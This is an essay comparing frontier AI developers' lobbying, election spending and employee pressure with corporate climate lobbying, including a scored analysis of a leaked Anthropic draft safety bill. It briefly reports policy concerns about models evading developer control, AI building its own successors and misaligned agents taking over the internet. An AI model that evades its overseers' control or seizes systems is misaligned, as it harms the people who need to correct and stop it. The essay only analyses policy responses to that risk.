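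Toyota was one of the few companies with top scores for both transparency and oversight. In 2021 InfluenceMap had ranked it the third most obstructive company in the world on climate policy, behind ExxonMobil and Chevron. So a company can be unusually open about its lobbying and still lobby against climate policy.

The EU requires large companies to report on sustainability, and its 2023 reporting standard covers their political contributions, the main topics they lobby on and, briefly, their main positions, which US forms leave out. But a company has to disclose this information only if it judges the subject material, and the EU has since cut the rules back heavily. In April 2025 it gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years. In February 2026 it limited the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. The simplified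 standard drafted in 2025 kept a disclosure on political influence and lobbying.

The big European subsidiaries of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta will probably have to report for 2027. A non-EU parent company must report for 2028 if its group earns more than €450 million a year in the EU and has an EU subsidiary or branch earning more than €200 million. Those four companies easily qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic very probably will too, whether listed or not, and SpaceX may qualify through its satellite internet business. Mistral, as a French company, is covered once it passes the limits for staff and turnover. The parent companies' first reports aren't due until 2029, and they may contain little about lobbying because the Commission has put off writing the standard for them. Finding out what these companies are asking Congress for in 2026 will therefore require other sources.

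### How a climate score works

InfluenceMap sorts its evidence about a company by area of climate policy, such as carbon taxes or renewable energy. An analyst gives each piece of evidence a score s from −2 (opposition) to +2 (strong support). The overall result is an average in which more important evidence gets a larger weight w:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

InfluenceMap converts this to a percentage and makes a further adjustment for the company's trade associations.

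An analyst can't score a company's lobbying without a benchmark. InfluenceMap takes its benchmarks from the UN's panel of climate scientists and from government proposals for meeting the goal of the Paris Agreement. A company that disputes its score will still have trouble disputing that goal, particularly if it has endorsed the agreement.

AI has no agreed target against which to score lobbying. Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls for audits and evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI systems building their own successors, and a slower pace of development. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called it a step in the right direction but wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. A scorer who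 shared Sacks's view would grade the plan poorly for being too strict, while one who shared Lifland's would give it a middling grade at best for being too lax.

### One bill, two benchmarks

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published the full text of the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Outsiders rarely get such direct evidence of what a company asks for in private, so the bill is a good test of how much the benchmark matters.

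The draft would require independent evaluators to assess frontier developers and their models periodically. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would have 72 hours to report it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Commerce could then ask a federal court to block the model, but no other agency or official could suspend it. The federal law would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, though Stanciuc notes that child safety and civil rights laws would survive.

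One possible benchmark is Anthropic's own stated policy goals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, the company called for authority to block dangerous models, going beyond current law and "existing proposals in Congress". It wanted qualified evaluators working to set standards, and strong security. It also said Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework.

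Another is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The scores below are illustrative judgments, based largely on Hashim's comparison of the two bills. The draft scores +1 where it meets Anthropic's framework or is stronger than FRONTIER, 0 where it partly meets the framework or is about the same as FRONTIER, and −1 where it falls short.

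| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Against its June framework | Against FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Periodic evaluation | +1 | 0 |
| Standards for evaluators | Evaluators certify themselves | −1 | −1 |
| Power to block a model | Commerce must convince a court | −1 | −1 |
| State AI laws | Overrides several kinds | −1 | 0 |
| Developers' security | Good provisions | +1 | +1 |
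| Loss of control and automated AI research | Covers both, but automated research is no ground for blocking | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | −1 | 0 |

The draft falls short of what Anthropic said it wanted but scores level with the rival bill, FRONTIER. The two results differ largely because of how each benchmark treats state law. Anthropic had set a strict condition for overriding state law, and the draft doesn't meet it because its rules on evaluators and blocking are weaker than the framework's. FRONTIER would override many of the same state laws, so a scorer who used it as the benchmark would find little to criticise in the draft's override.

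Hashim saw the same strengths and weaknesses but gave more weight to evaluators and blocking, so he concluded that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER. That seems right. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Before blocking a model, a court would have to consider the harm that doing so might cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. If the rows for evaluators and blocking count double, the totals fall to −3 and −2, and the draft fails by both benchmarks.

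The score also depends on which statement the draft is compared with. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a separate essay with the same title, compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should block or reverse their release if they didn't meet high safety standards. An aircraft maker has to show that a plane is safe before it flies, whereas under the draft the government would have to show that a model was dangerous. By September Amodei was more worried. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and argued for slowing model improvement. The draft did nothing to slow it. But if a scorer used Anthropic's position in 2025, when it mainly wanted developers to be transparent about their testing, the draft would look fairly ambitious.

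### Anthropic's reply

At first Anthropic defended the whole draft. Bot Mutiny reports that a spokesperson told *Politico* the draft represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

A few days later Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, gave a longer answer. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the text with a few offices. He said the draft took its damage thresholds directly from California law and left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to have been written into legislative language. He promised to revise the section on state laws so that states could still set standards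 for evaluators and make rules about a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said that courts should guard against abuse of a power as large as blocking, but that the bar shouldn't be so high that the government could never use it.

The point about timing is a good reason to judge the draft by the June framework instead of the September essay. Anthropic also had grounds to fear abuse. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the draft, accepts that the danger is real and says the government had already acted against one of the company's models, Fable 5, in an ad hoc way. But he thinks officials should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents can't be undone. Cimino had compared the draft to workplace safety law, but Mowshowitz replies that even under that law, the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the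 employer.

According to EconoTimes, Amodei gave quite a different account in December. He said that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, that the wording on state law was too broad, and that he hadn't read the text himself. He also said that the company's position on regulation hadn't changed.

This is hard to reconcile with the October statement that the bill represented Anthropic's framework. If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic's lobbyists gave Congress a text that broke one of the company's published conditions, and its chief executive didn't know. Climate lobbying has a similar problem. Thomas O'Neill, who founded Danu, told Trellis that the people who handle government relations have their own agenda, usually "to hold back regulations, to protect the company". They often work apart from the sustainability staff who write the company's promises. Requiring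 a senior executive to check any draft bill against the company's public positions before lobbyists circulate it would cost almost nothing. Fewer than 1 per cent of companies in Danu's study got top marks for this kind of oversight.

Within four days of the draft's publication, Anthropic promised to change it. Chevron took about six months to respond to a majority vote, and its report found nothing to correct. A promise to rewrite a clause is weaker evidence than a revision, and Anthropic depends more than most companies on a reputation for caring about safety, so its response may not be typical. Even so, this is about the best evidence available that disclosure can affect an AI developer's lobbying. The text became public through a leak, since the company's quarterly filing didn't have to include it.

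### Existing ratings of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has come closest to scoring developers' policy conduct. For its AI Safety Index of July 2025, staff gathered evidence on 33 indicators, including lobbying on safety bills, and a panel of experts graded seven companies in six areas. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each got an F.

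These grades are a poor measure of lobbying, because it was only one indicator among many. A developer that fought every safety bill could make up for it with good testing or a strong whistleblowing policy. The institute also has a stake in the debates it judges, because it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. A company with a bad grade can therefore dismiss it as an opponent's opinion more easily than an oil company can dismiss the Paris goal, though this doesn't make the institute's evidence wrong.

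The LessWrong record of September 2025 gives more detail on lobbying, but it relies on one critic's judgment and doesn't produce a score. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is the first in a series of close readings of developers' policy proposals. It found that OpenAI had specified in much more detail how federal law should override state law than how anyone would measure risk or appoint assessors. This comparison needed no agreed policy target, because a reader can see which parts of a proposal are detailed and which are vague. But the series covers what companies publish, which may differ from what their lobbyists circulate.

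### Holding companies to their own words

A scorer without an agreed benchmark can still check whether a company's lobbying matches what the company itself says about the risk. Chevron's filers did something like this, and so did As You Sow when it held technology companies to their climate commitments. This test doesn't require agreement on how dangerous AI is. Because the company wrote the standard itself, it also can't easily complain that its critics chose an unfair one.

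The serious objection is that the test rewards companies that say little about risk. Suppose a scorer gives each company two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the strictness of the rules its stated views imply and one for the strictness of the rules it lobbies for.

| | Rules its stated views imply | Rules it lobbies for | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that warns of catastrophe | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Developer that plays down the danger | 1 | 1 | 0 |

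The second developer gets a perfect score for consistency even though it lobbies for much weaker rules.

The fight over SB 1047 is a real example. Altman and Hassabis had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but Zuckerberg had not. A scorer testing for self-consistency would therefore judge Meta more leniently than OpenAI or Google for trying to defeat the same bill. The test would give executives another reason to stop warning people, besides the fear that a plaintiff might quote their warnings in court.

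A scorer can reduce this problem by publishing both the gap and the strictness of the rules a company lobbies for. The quiet developer would then have a gap of 0 and a strictness score of 1 out of 10. But rating strictness brings back the problem of the missing benchmark, since people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about whether stricter rules are better. Another option is to treat silence as a failure. CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data, gives an F to companies that don't answer its questionnaire. An AI scorer could ask every developer how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and which laws it supports, and fail those that refuse to answer. That would stop companies gaining from silence, though they could still gain from claiming that the danger was small.

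Promises that developers have made together are harder to avoid. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all promised to say what level of risk from their models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below that level. A scorer can apply that promise to Meta as easily as to Anthropic. But the companies said nothing about accepting a law that would require this, so a developer could keep all its Seoul commitments and still lobby against a bill that would make them compulsory.

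## A concentrated industry, its trade groups and its election money

The Seoul promises needed only seven signatures to cover most American frontier AI development. A similar promise on climate would have needed thousands of oil producers, utilities, carmakers and airlines to sign. American frontier AI development is concentrated in a few companies. Under the argument against transfer, this is a reason for pessimism, because a handful of developers can easily agree on a position and lobby for it together.

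Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic as the chief rivals in developing advanced models, followed by Google, Meta and SpaceX. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage of the market and adding the results. If these five companies split a market equally, it would score

5 × 20² = 2,000

and any unequal split would score higher. The merger guidelines that US regulators adopted in 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The real figure for frontier AI could be lower, because Chinese and European developers also sell models.

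For lobbying, the number of companies that would have to agree to change the industry's course matters more. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Whether or not the companies made such an agreement, the plaintiffs evidently thought four were enough to slow AI development.

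### Why small groups lobby well

The economist Mancur Olson explained in The Logic of Collective Action (1965) why small groups act together more easily. Defeating a law helps every company in an industry, including those that paid nothing towards the campaign, so each is tempted to let the others pay.

Suppose that defeating a bill is worth V to an industry of n equal companies, and that the campaign costs C. A company would pay for the whole campaign by itself if

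V / n > C

If V is $1 billion and C is $50 million, this is true with fewer than 20 companies. With five developers, each would gain $200 million and could sensibly pay the full $50 million. With 100 companies, each would gain only $10 million and would wait for someone else to pay. The public is in a far worse position than either group, since a safety law might benefit hundreds of millions of people by a little each.

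Olson's argument applies only if the companies want to defeat the same law. If they disagree, being few in number helps both sides. The small number of companies also helps campaigners, who had to watch hundreds of companies on climate (InfluenceMap assessed 293) but could follow every American frontier developer with a small staff.

A concentrated industry may also have fewer companies with a commercial reason to lobby for regulation. Some utilities and carmakers stood to gain from climate laws. An AI safety law would probably benefit auditors, security companies and any developer that already meets the standard, but of these only the developers are very large.

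Many other companies also lobby on AI, however. Public Citizen found that more than 1,000 clients lobbied on it in 2025. They hired 6,110 lobbyists, counting a lobbyist once for each client. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google hired 211 of these, or about 3.5 per cent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 31 clients with the most lobbyists. Other clients included hospitals, retailers and film companies, which might want developers to be responsible when a model fails, but might equally want no rules on how they use AI themselves.

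### Winners and losers from the Waxman-Markey bill

Companies lobbied on both sides of the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which failed. Meng and Rode used share prices to estimate how much each listed company stood to gain or lose from the bill, then combined those estimates with lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. The expected winners outspent the expected losers, according to EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, but the losers' lobbying had more effect. Overall, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55 per cent to 42 per cent.

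Their $60 billion figure for the social cost is the 13-point fall multiplied by the bill's value to society. They must therefore have valued the bill at about

$60 billion / 0.13 = $460 billion

McMahon sets out the estimate's limits in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. Meng and Rode studied a single bill and had no data on private companies or advocacy groups, though listed companies accounted for about 86 per cent of lobbying spending. They also couldn't be certain how much other events mattered, such as the BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority.

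If the same pattern holds for AI, opponents of a safety bill would get more for each dollar they spend than its supporters would. The bill would also have fewer rich supporters than Waxman-Markey did.

They also found that lobbying had diminishing returns, according to emLab, an environmental research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which is more encouraging for campaigners. As an illustration, if the effect of lobbying against a bill grew with the square root of the money spent, losing one of 100 equal opponents would reduce that effect by only 0.5 per cent, while losing one of five would reduce it by 10.6 per cent. Persuading one company to stop therefore weakens the lobbying much more in a concentrated industry.

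Meng and Rode also suggest that legislators could improve a climate bill's chances by choosing carefully which companies receive free emissions permits. SB 53 is somewhat similar in that it reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, which gives start-ups less reason to oppose it. It is harder to win over the largest developers with concessions without undermining the law, since they are the companies it is meant to restrain.

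### How Shell left a trade association

The mining company BHP published a review of its trade associations in 2017, and Shell promised one to its investors in late 2018, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019).

Shell examined 19 trade associations and found itself aligned with nine, somewhat misaligned with nine, and materially misaligned with one, the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), as Offshore Technology reports. Shell and AFPM disagreed about the Paris Agreement, carbon pricing, fuel mandates and methane. Shell announced in April 2019 that it would not renew its AFPM membership for 2020. Axios' *Shell will leave lobbying group in climate policy split* (2019) described this as a sign that some oil giants, mostly European, were moving faster on climate than the rest of the industry.

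Shell quit one trade group over its climate positions but stayed in the American Petroleum Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, saying it would try to change them from inside (Mufson, 2019, *Shell Quits Trade Group Over Climate-Change Positions*). The Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the exit but criticised Shell for continuing to fund groups that spread climate disinformation. That criticism is fair, because a company that grades its own trade associations can put the ones it most wants to keep in the middle category.

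Shell's exit from AFPM may still have done some good. When the association softened its opposition to carbon pricing, Chevron, which had stayed, took some of the credit, but Shell's departure could just as easily have caused the change.

### What a membership review would find in AI

The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any company, by Public Citizen's count. The Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for large technology companies, had 45. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Google joined a newer group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and ExxonMobil.

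A review would be most useful where an association fought a rule that its member supported. Microsoft has this conflict with the Chamber over climate, but no case over AI safety is as well documented. The two coalitions lobby mostly about data centres, where their members probably agree with them, so Anthropic could honestly review its membership of the Data Center Coalition and find no conflict.

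Most of the developers' recorded lobbying also seems to be direct. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their associated trade associations at $20 million. Tech Oversight (2026) lists nine companies' own spending, which adds up to $19.9 million and leaves almost nothing for the associations. But the $20 million must omit nearly all of the Chamber's spending, which runs to tens of millions of dollars a year. The figures show that developers don't depend on associations to lobby for them, but not that associations are unimportant.

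Spending on direct lobbying is growing quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). In the second quarter, Google spent $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026).

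Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients in 2025. None of these totals separates lobbying for stricter rules from lobbying against them, and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

### Money for the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their backers spent far more on elections than the leading developers spent on lobbyists. Developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to non-profits that don't disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

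Leading the Future, the largest network, began in August 2025 with $100 million in commitments. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to back AI-friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. It copied Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward its allies and frighten its critics. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page on the writer Molly White's campaign-finance tracker, describes separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, a later one that supports data centres, and a non-profit that can hide its donors.

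By April 2026, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Citation Needed could trace only $80.8 million to the group's super PACs. The rest may have gone to the group's non-profit, where outsiders can't check it.

Meta set up its own committees. In August 2025 it confirmed a California super PAC and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars, according to Particle News. By 6 March 2026, other Meta-linked committees had spent $1.6 million on races, while Leading the Future had spent $11.3 million, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026).

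Public First, a rival network, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic donated to a non-profit associated with the network on the condition that the money not be used on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to a pro-regulation super PAC (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic's condition keeps its own money out of campaigns, but a gift that pays for a group's other work can free other donors' money for elections.

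| Network | Known sources | Who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen $25m; Ben Horowitz $25m; Greg and Anna Brockman $25m | Individuals |
| Public First | Amodei $1m; Anthropic at least $40m, not for elections | An individual and a company |
| Meta's committees | Meta, which planned tens of millions | A company |

The two rival networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, by Citation Needed's count, which suggests that Public First's side spent about $13 million in his favour. Bores lost in June and later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

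After that race, Leading the Future became more cautious. It had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October, although it reported having $34 million in cash. Sledge found that 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

### How the candidates did

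Leading the Future spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. This was the industry's largest bet of the general election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the Republicans AI super PACs backed also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

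Crypto and AI groups together spent $250 million, but by the morning after the election their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of that money was crypto's, so the results are weak evidence about AI. Half of Leading the Future's spending also supported Republicans in an election that Democrats won, so its candidates might have lost regardless of what voters thought of AI. However, Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, partly credits Democratic victories to voters' anger about data centres.

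Super PACs can exaggerate their success by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She argues that crypto's influence in Congress depends largely on legislators' fear of its money, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. The same is probably true of AI, although legislators considering sponsoring a strict bill may remember Bores's case better than Graham's.

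### Donations that reviews miss

A review of OpenAI's trade associations would not mention Leading the Future, because OpenAI isn't a member and the donation came from its president. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that Citation Needed traced, or 93 per cent. The only corporate money that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists among the top donations to the lead super PAC is $100,000 from Perplexity, an AI search company.

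The Brockmans' $25 million was about eleven times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. A shareholder proposal, a membership review or an accurate lobbying report could cover all of OpenAI's own lobbying and still omit the Brockmans' larger gift. OpenAI's directors might not be able to forbid such gifts, since California law restricts employers' control over their employees' political activity.

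They could still ask senior executives to disclose political gifts that concern the company's business, and say publicly when those gifts conflict with its policy. Brockman's case suggests a personal donor can feel pressure from inside the company. He told staff in the autumn of 2026 that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits employees with his backing out.

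Andreessen and Horowitz don't work for a frontier developer, so OpenAI's staff have no such leverage over them, though any pension fund that invests with their firm might. Meta's committees are easier to influence in theory, because the company set them up and a shareholder could file a proposal about them, but Zuckerberg would decide the vote.

Even the official spending records can be hard to follow. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's reporting, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

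### Twenty-seven kinds of influence

Donations and lobbying are only some of the ways AI companies influence regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27, including private meetings, jobs for former officials, research funding, threats to withdraw investment, and public claims that rules are unfair. They searched 100 news articles for these methods and found 249 instances.

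Two researchers read each article separately and marked the kinds of influence it described, then met to settle their differences. The most common kinds were trying to shape public debate and research, and evading existing laws or interpreting them self-servingly. The most frequent justification, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

The counts are much less reliable than the list. Before their discussions, the two readers had marked exactly the same kinds in only 21 of the 100 articles and had no kinds in common in 35. Another team could easily have reached different totals. Twenty-five of the articles came from the researchers' own collection of articles about industry influence, so they were expected to contain a lot of it. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around three periods of AI summits and negotiations, the last in early 2025, before Leading the Future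 existed.

News coverage is also a poor measure of how often something happens. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. Companies lobbied constantly during those periods, but a routine meeting with a legislator rarely makes the news. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of these tactics changed a law, so the counts do not easily support their advice that policymakers treat capture as an emergency.

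The list is useful to campaigners. A company could keep a promise to stop lobbying against safety laws and still fund friendly research, hire the officials who regulate it, or interpret an existing law in its own favor.

### Do the developers really disagree?

Campaign Legal Center comes close to treating the developers as a bloc when it groups OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors trying to elect candidates who will advance their preferred policies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a respected theory that lends support to this suspicion. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. Rapid innovation, an information advantage over regulators and concentrated resources make this more likely in AI.

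But the developers have taken opposite sides even when it was expensive. Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. In the Bores race, networks with money from people at each company spent a combined $21.3 million on opposite sides, money that could have been saved if the companies had secretly agreed.

Quite possibly, the disagreement is real and each company also wants rules that suit it. Anthropic may support safety testing partly because it expects to pass the tests more cheaply than its competitors. The companies that lobbied for Waxman-Markey also expected to profit from it, and the bill's supporters were right to want their help. A legislator who needs votes for a testing law should care more about whether the law would reduce risk than about Anthropic's motives.

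Self-interest does make the help less reliable, because a company can be expected to stop supporting a law once the law is no longer useful to it. Anthropic's draft bill, which fell short of the company's own published framework, is an example of what this would look like. The developers also share an interest in cheap electricity, quick approval for data centres and a single national rule instead of fifty state ones.

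The divisions have also shifted. OpenAI now supports some of the state laws it once fought, while its president's money has paid for campaigns against candidates who favour them. In 2026, Leading the Future's investors opposed regulation more consistently than OpenAI did. The few companies developing frontier AI are therefore unlikely to lobby as a bloc, but it would be a mistake to rely on one friendly developer.

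### Promises that competitors can't make together

Developers often say they can't slow down alone. Promising to slow down together could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. The suit that AP reported in September shows that this danger is real, since it claims that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies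 were sincere in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse.

Ferguson's inference is too quick. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might ask for a law and also for permission to cooperate until Congress passed one. But a broad exemption could let the leading developers protect their position by delaying products or keeping prices high, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from caution.

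AI developers may not need a broad antitrust exemption. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing information about a dangerous flaw is much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) about the harder case, an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

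The Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects joint lobbying from antitrust liability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could face an antitrust lawsuit for agreeing to delay their models by a month, but they could jointly ask Congress to require the same delay of every developer.

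## Pressure from employees and customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could legally jointly ask Congress for stricter rules, but their executives would have to want to. Employees and customers can press executives to do this without owning shares, because a developer needs its employees' work and its customers' money.

### The climate campaign inside Amazon

Amazon employees first pressed the company for a climate plan as shareholders, when 28 current and former staff co-filed a proposal in late 2018, according to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Thousands of Amazon Employees Sign Open Letter Asking for a Company-Wide Plan*. More than 8,700 workers eventually signed the group's open letter to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, and the board.

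The signatories wanted Amazon to cut its emissions and stop helping oil companies find new deposits. They also asked it to push for climate laws and criticised its donations to 68 members of Congress who, according to Ethical Consumer, had voted against climate legislation at every opportunity in 2018.

Shareholders rejected the proposal in May 2019, although ISS and Glass Lewis, two of the largest proxy advisers, supported it. The board said Amazon was already doing what the employees wanted, according to HR Dive. The employees then planned a walkout for that September, and more than 1,700 pledged to join. The night before the walkout, Bezos announced the Climate Pledge, a promise to reach net zero by 2040. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Who We Are* presents the pledge as Amazon finally doing what its workers had demanded.

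Amazon must have been working on the pledge for some time, but the date of the announcement is hard to explain without the walkout. The employees got much less on politics. Bezos said Amazon would take a hard look at its donations to politicians who denied climate change, but he made no commitment to change them.

In January 2020 more than 300 employees publicly criticised Amazon's climate record, although they said company policy put their jobs at risk for doing so (Fortune (2020)). That April, Amazon fired two of the group's leaders, who had also been organising support for warehouse workers. It settled the resulting labour case in 2021 and gave the two leaders back pay.

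The advocacy group ClimateVoice asked Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google to spend at least a fifth of their lobbying budgets on climate policy, Holder reported in *Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Google urged to ramp-up pro-climate action lobbying*. InfluenceMap's *Big Tech Quiet on Climate Policy* (2021) found that those four companies and Microsoft devoted 4 per cent of their federal lobbying to climate in 2019 and 2020. According to Treehugger, the figure was about 6 per cent in the year to June 2021, while big oil companies averaged 38 per cent in 2019 and 2020.

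The companies would still have had to more than triple their effort to reach a fifth. ClimateVoice may have had little to do with even the small rise, since a new president had just taken office with a large climate agenda, which gave everyone more to lobby about. Amazon's employees won a promise about the company's own emissions, but neither campaign won a comparable promise about lobbying.

### Why AI researchers are harder to ignore

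A frontier developer can't replace its best researchers as easily as Amazon could replace most of the people who signed its employees' letter. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for these researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

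If replacing one of these researchers costs $100 million, losing ten would cost $1 billion. Few other lobbying remedies threaten a loss that large, which could rival what a developer expects to lose from a safety law. A researcher who dislikes OpenAI's politics can apply to Anthropic. Unhappy staff need only one alternative employer, which weakens the argument that employee pressure won't transfer because they have few alternatives.

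Stock is the main thing that discourages researchers from putting pressure on their employers. An employee with $20 million of shares that vest evenly over four years gives up $15 million by leaving after the first year. A rival developer may replace that money, but a university or a campaign group can't. Until May 2024, OpenAI also told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them.

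Many employees also believe in what they're building. A researcher who thinks their employer is the most careful developer may decide that quitting would only help a less careful one. Even people who would quit over a dangerous release may not care enough to quit over a liability clause in an Illinois bill. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff agreed on what they wanted when they forced the board to take Altman back in 2023, but they are unlikely to agree as widely on a bill.

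Researchers can now put pressure on AI developers by threatening to leave, but they may not keep this power for long. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as describing a business plan built on AI that improves AI. If that plan works, the company will need fewer researchers.

### What staff objections have changed

In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI publicly urged California's governor to sign SB 1047. Several of their employers were trying to defeat it. None of those companies changed sides, and the governor vetoed the bill.

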